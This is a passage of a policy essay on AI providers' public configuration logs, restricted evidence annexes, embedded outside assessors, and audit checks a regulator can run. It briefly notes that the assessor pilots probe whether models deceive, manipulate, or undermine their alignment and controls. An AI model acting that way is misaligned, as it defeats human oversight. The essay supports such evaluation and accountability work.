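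A bare hash can help an investigator too. Suppose the chatbot in entry 4127 recommends a dangerous dose to someone, and a court orders the provider to hand over the build that was running that day. The investigator can hash the file and compare the result with the log to detect whether the provider has substituted a safer build. But if the provider has deleted the old build, the hash proves only that the provider once registered some file. A rule that accepts bare hashes must therefore specify how long providers have to keep the files.

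The evidence for deterrence is mixed. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation described the change as positive, but some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records. In one account, people changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. An append-only log would preserve both edits, but it wouldn't prevent a false entry. Public logging didn't prevent Fina's mistakes either, though those came from carelessness, which is harder to deter than dishonesty.

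A log also preserves what the provider said at the time. American courts judge a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when making it. Brandes quotes a 2020 Supreme Court ruling that lets an agency elaborate on its original reason later but not supply a new one. No such rule binds AI providers, but a dated entry lets a reader compare the provider's original reason with any it gives later. If the provider logs "too many false positives" as its reason in November and tells a regulator in March that it was responding to an outage, the regulator can ask why the accounts differ. Even the entry "improved reliability" has some value, because the provider can't later claim that it warned the public about 100 extra misses a day.

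None of these benefits requires anyone to understand the entry on the day it appears, so a bare log can be worth keeping even if the pharmacist learns nothing from it. Keeping one also takes few resources. But it would be a mistake to count it as public oversight of current changes.

### Restricted annexes and outside assessors

Providers have legitimate reasons to withhold detail. Publishing recall for each type of attack would help attackers. A full list of the components in a serving build could reveal a library with a known flaw before every server has the fix. Competitors could copy prompts and routing rules that took months to develop. Anthropic similarly says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

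A provider can meet these concerns by splitting the entry in two. In the public part, it lists which fields changed, what it expects to happen, and what kind of evidence it has withheld and why. It puts the evidence itself in a restricted annex, which an outside assessor reads. The public part also includes a hash of the annex, so the provider can't rewrite the annex undetected before the assessor or a court asks for it. SB 53 already has a similar rule for the documents it requires. A developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

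For entry 4127, the public part could read: "We measured how often the classifier misses harmful requests at both thresholds. We expect about 100 more misses a day. Results by type of attack are in the annex, because they would help people evade the classifier." The assessor would read the annex and add a signed statement on whether the results support the estimate of 100.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tested something similar on a larger scale. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff members company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Under the terms quoted by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), Anthropic can't veto publication. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data or model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

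The first results show how far an annex can help the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the categories announced in October. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed the redactions and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much of the argument is missing, but can't check it.

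METR also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it put the central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible, though it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

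The public sentence was defensible as a best estimate, but it didn't tell readers how close the estimate was to the threshold. They found out only because an assessor had read the private version and could talk about it. This is the best evidence so far that a restricted annex can make a public summary more informative, though only if the assessor may say publicly that the summary leaves out something important.

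OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, an AI interpretability company. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, with defined limits on access, investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests detect behaviours such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports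 that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

The OpenAI pilots examine models and tests, not changes to thresholds, and they last for weeks or months. A configuration log keeps growing, so an assessor who leaves in March can't vouch for an entry made in April. Reading annexes would have to be an ongoing job. Perhaps the assessor would read a fixed number of entries each month, chosen without telling the provider in advance.

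### Checks a regulator can run

A regulator can measure whether a log is empty. The table shows invented results for a log with 400 entries in a year.

| Check | Result | What the regulator can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Entries with a prediction that somebody later tested | 30 of 400 | For the other 370, nobody has checked the provider's account of the effect |
| Tested predictions that proved wrong | 0 of 30 | The provider is very good at predicting, or it predicts only what can hardly fail |
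| Entries with a reason that also appears word for word in another entry | 260 of 400 | Most of the reasons are stock phrases |
| Reasons that an outsider matched to the right changes | 1 of 10 | The reasons contain almost no information about the changes |
| Sampled entries where an outsider correctly explained which way behaviour moved | 17 of 30 | The outsider did little better than a coin |

For the matching check, the regulator takes ten entries, separates the reasons from the diffs, shuffles them and asks an outsider to pair them up. Someone who guesses will get one pair right on average, however many pairs there are. If the reasons are specific, an informed reader should match most of them correctly. The regulator should first remove names and numbers that appear in both a reason and its diff, or the reader can match the two without understanding either.

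The last check needs entries whose effect someone has measured, such as a rise or fall in refusals. The outsider sees the public entry but not the measurement, says which way behaviour moved, and explains why. A person who guesses will be right about 15 times out of 30, and will reach 20 or more only about 5% of the time, so 17 correct answers are weak evidence that the entries help. The explanations are worth reading too, because an outsider who is right for the wrong reason hasn't learned much from the entry.

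A provider that knows about these checks can prepare for them, for instance by predicting that recall will stay above 50%. To detect this, the regulator can ask someone to forecast the result before seeing the entry. If that forecast is just as precise, the provider's prediction adds no information.

The regulator should also compare the log with other evidence. Tessa and colleagues recommend automatic checks for missing, vague and implausible values, and requests for clarification when a company's data don't fit its other statements. For a configuration log, the most useful comparison is with the system's behaviour. If an outside monitor sees refusals double overnight and the log has no entry for that week, either the provider left out a change or something outside the logged fields changed. Either way, the regulator has a specific question to ask.

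The regulator's own reading also needs checking, as the Comptroller's second look at 32 audits showed. A different team can reread a sample of the entries the first team passed. The regulator can also test whether anyone else reads the log by adapting the Comptroller's test calls. With the provider's agreement, it registers a harmless but plainly wrong entry, such as a threshold of 6.0 on a scale that ends at 1, and notes how long it takes for somebody to ask about it. It then logs a correction that explains the test. If nobody asks within a month, more detailed entries won't help until somebody has the job of reading them.
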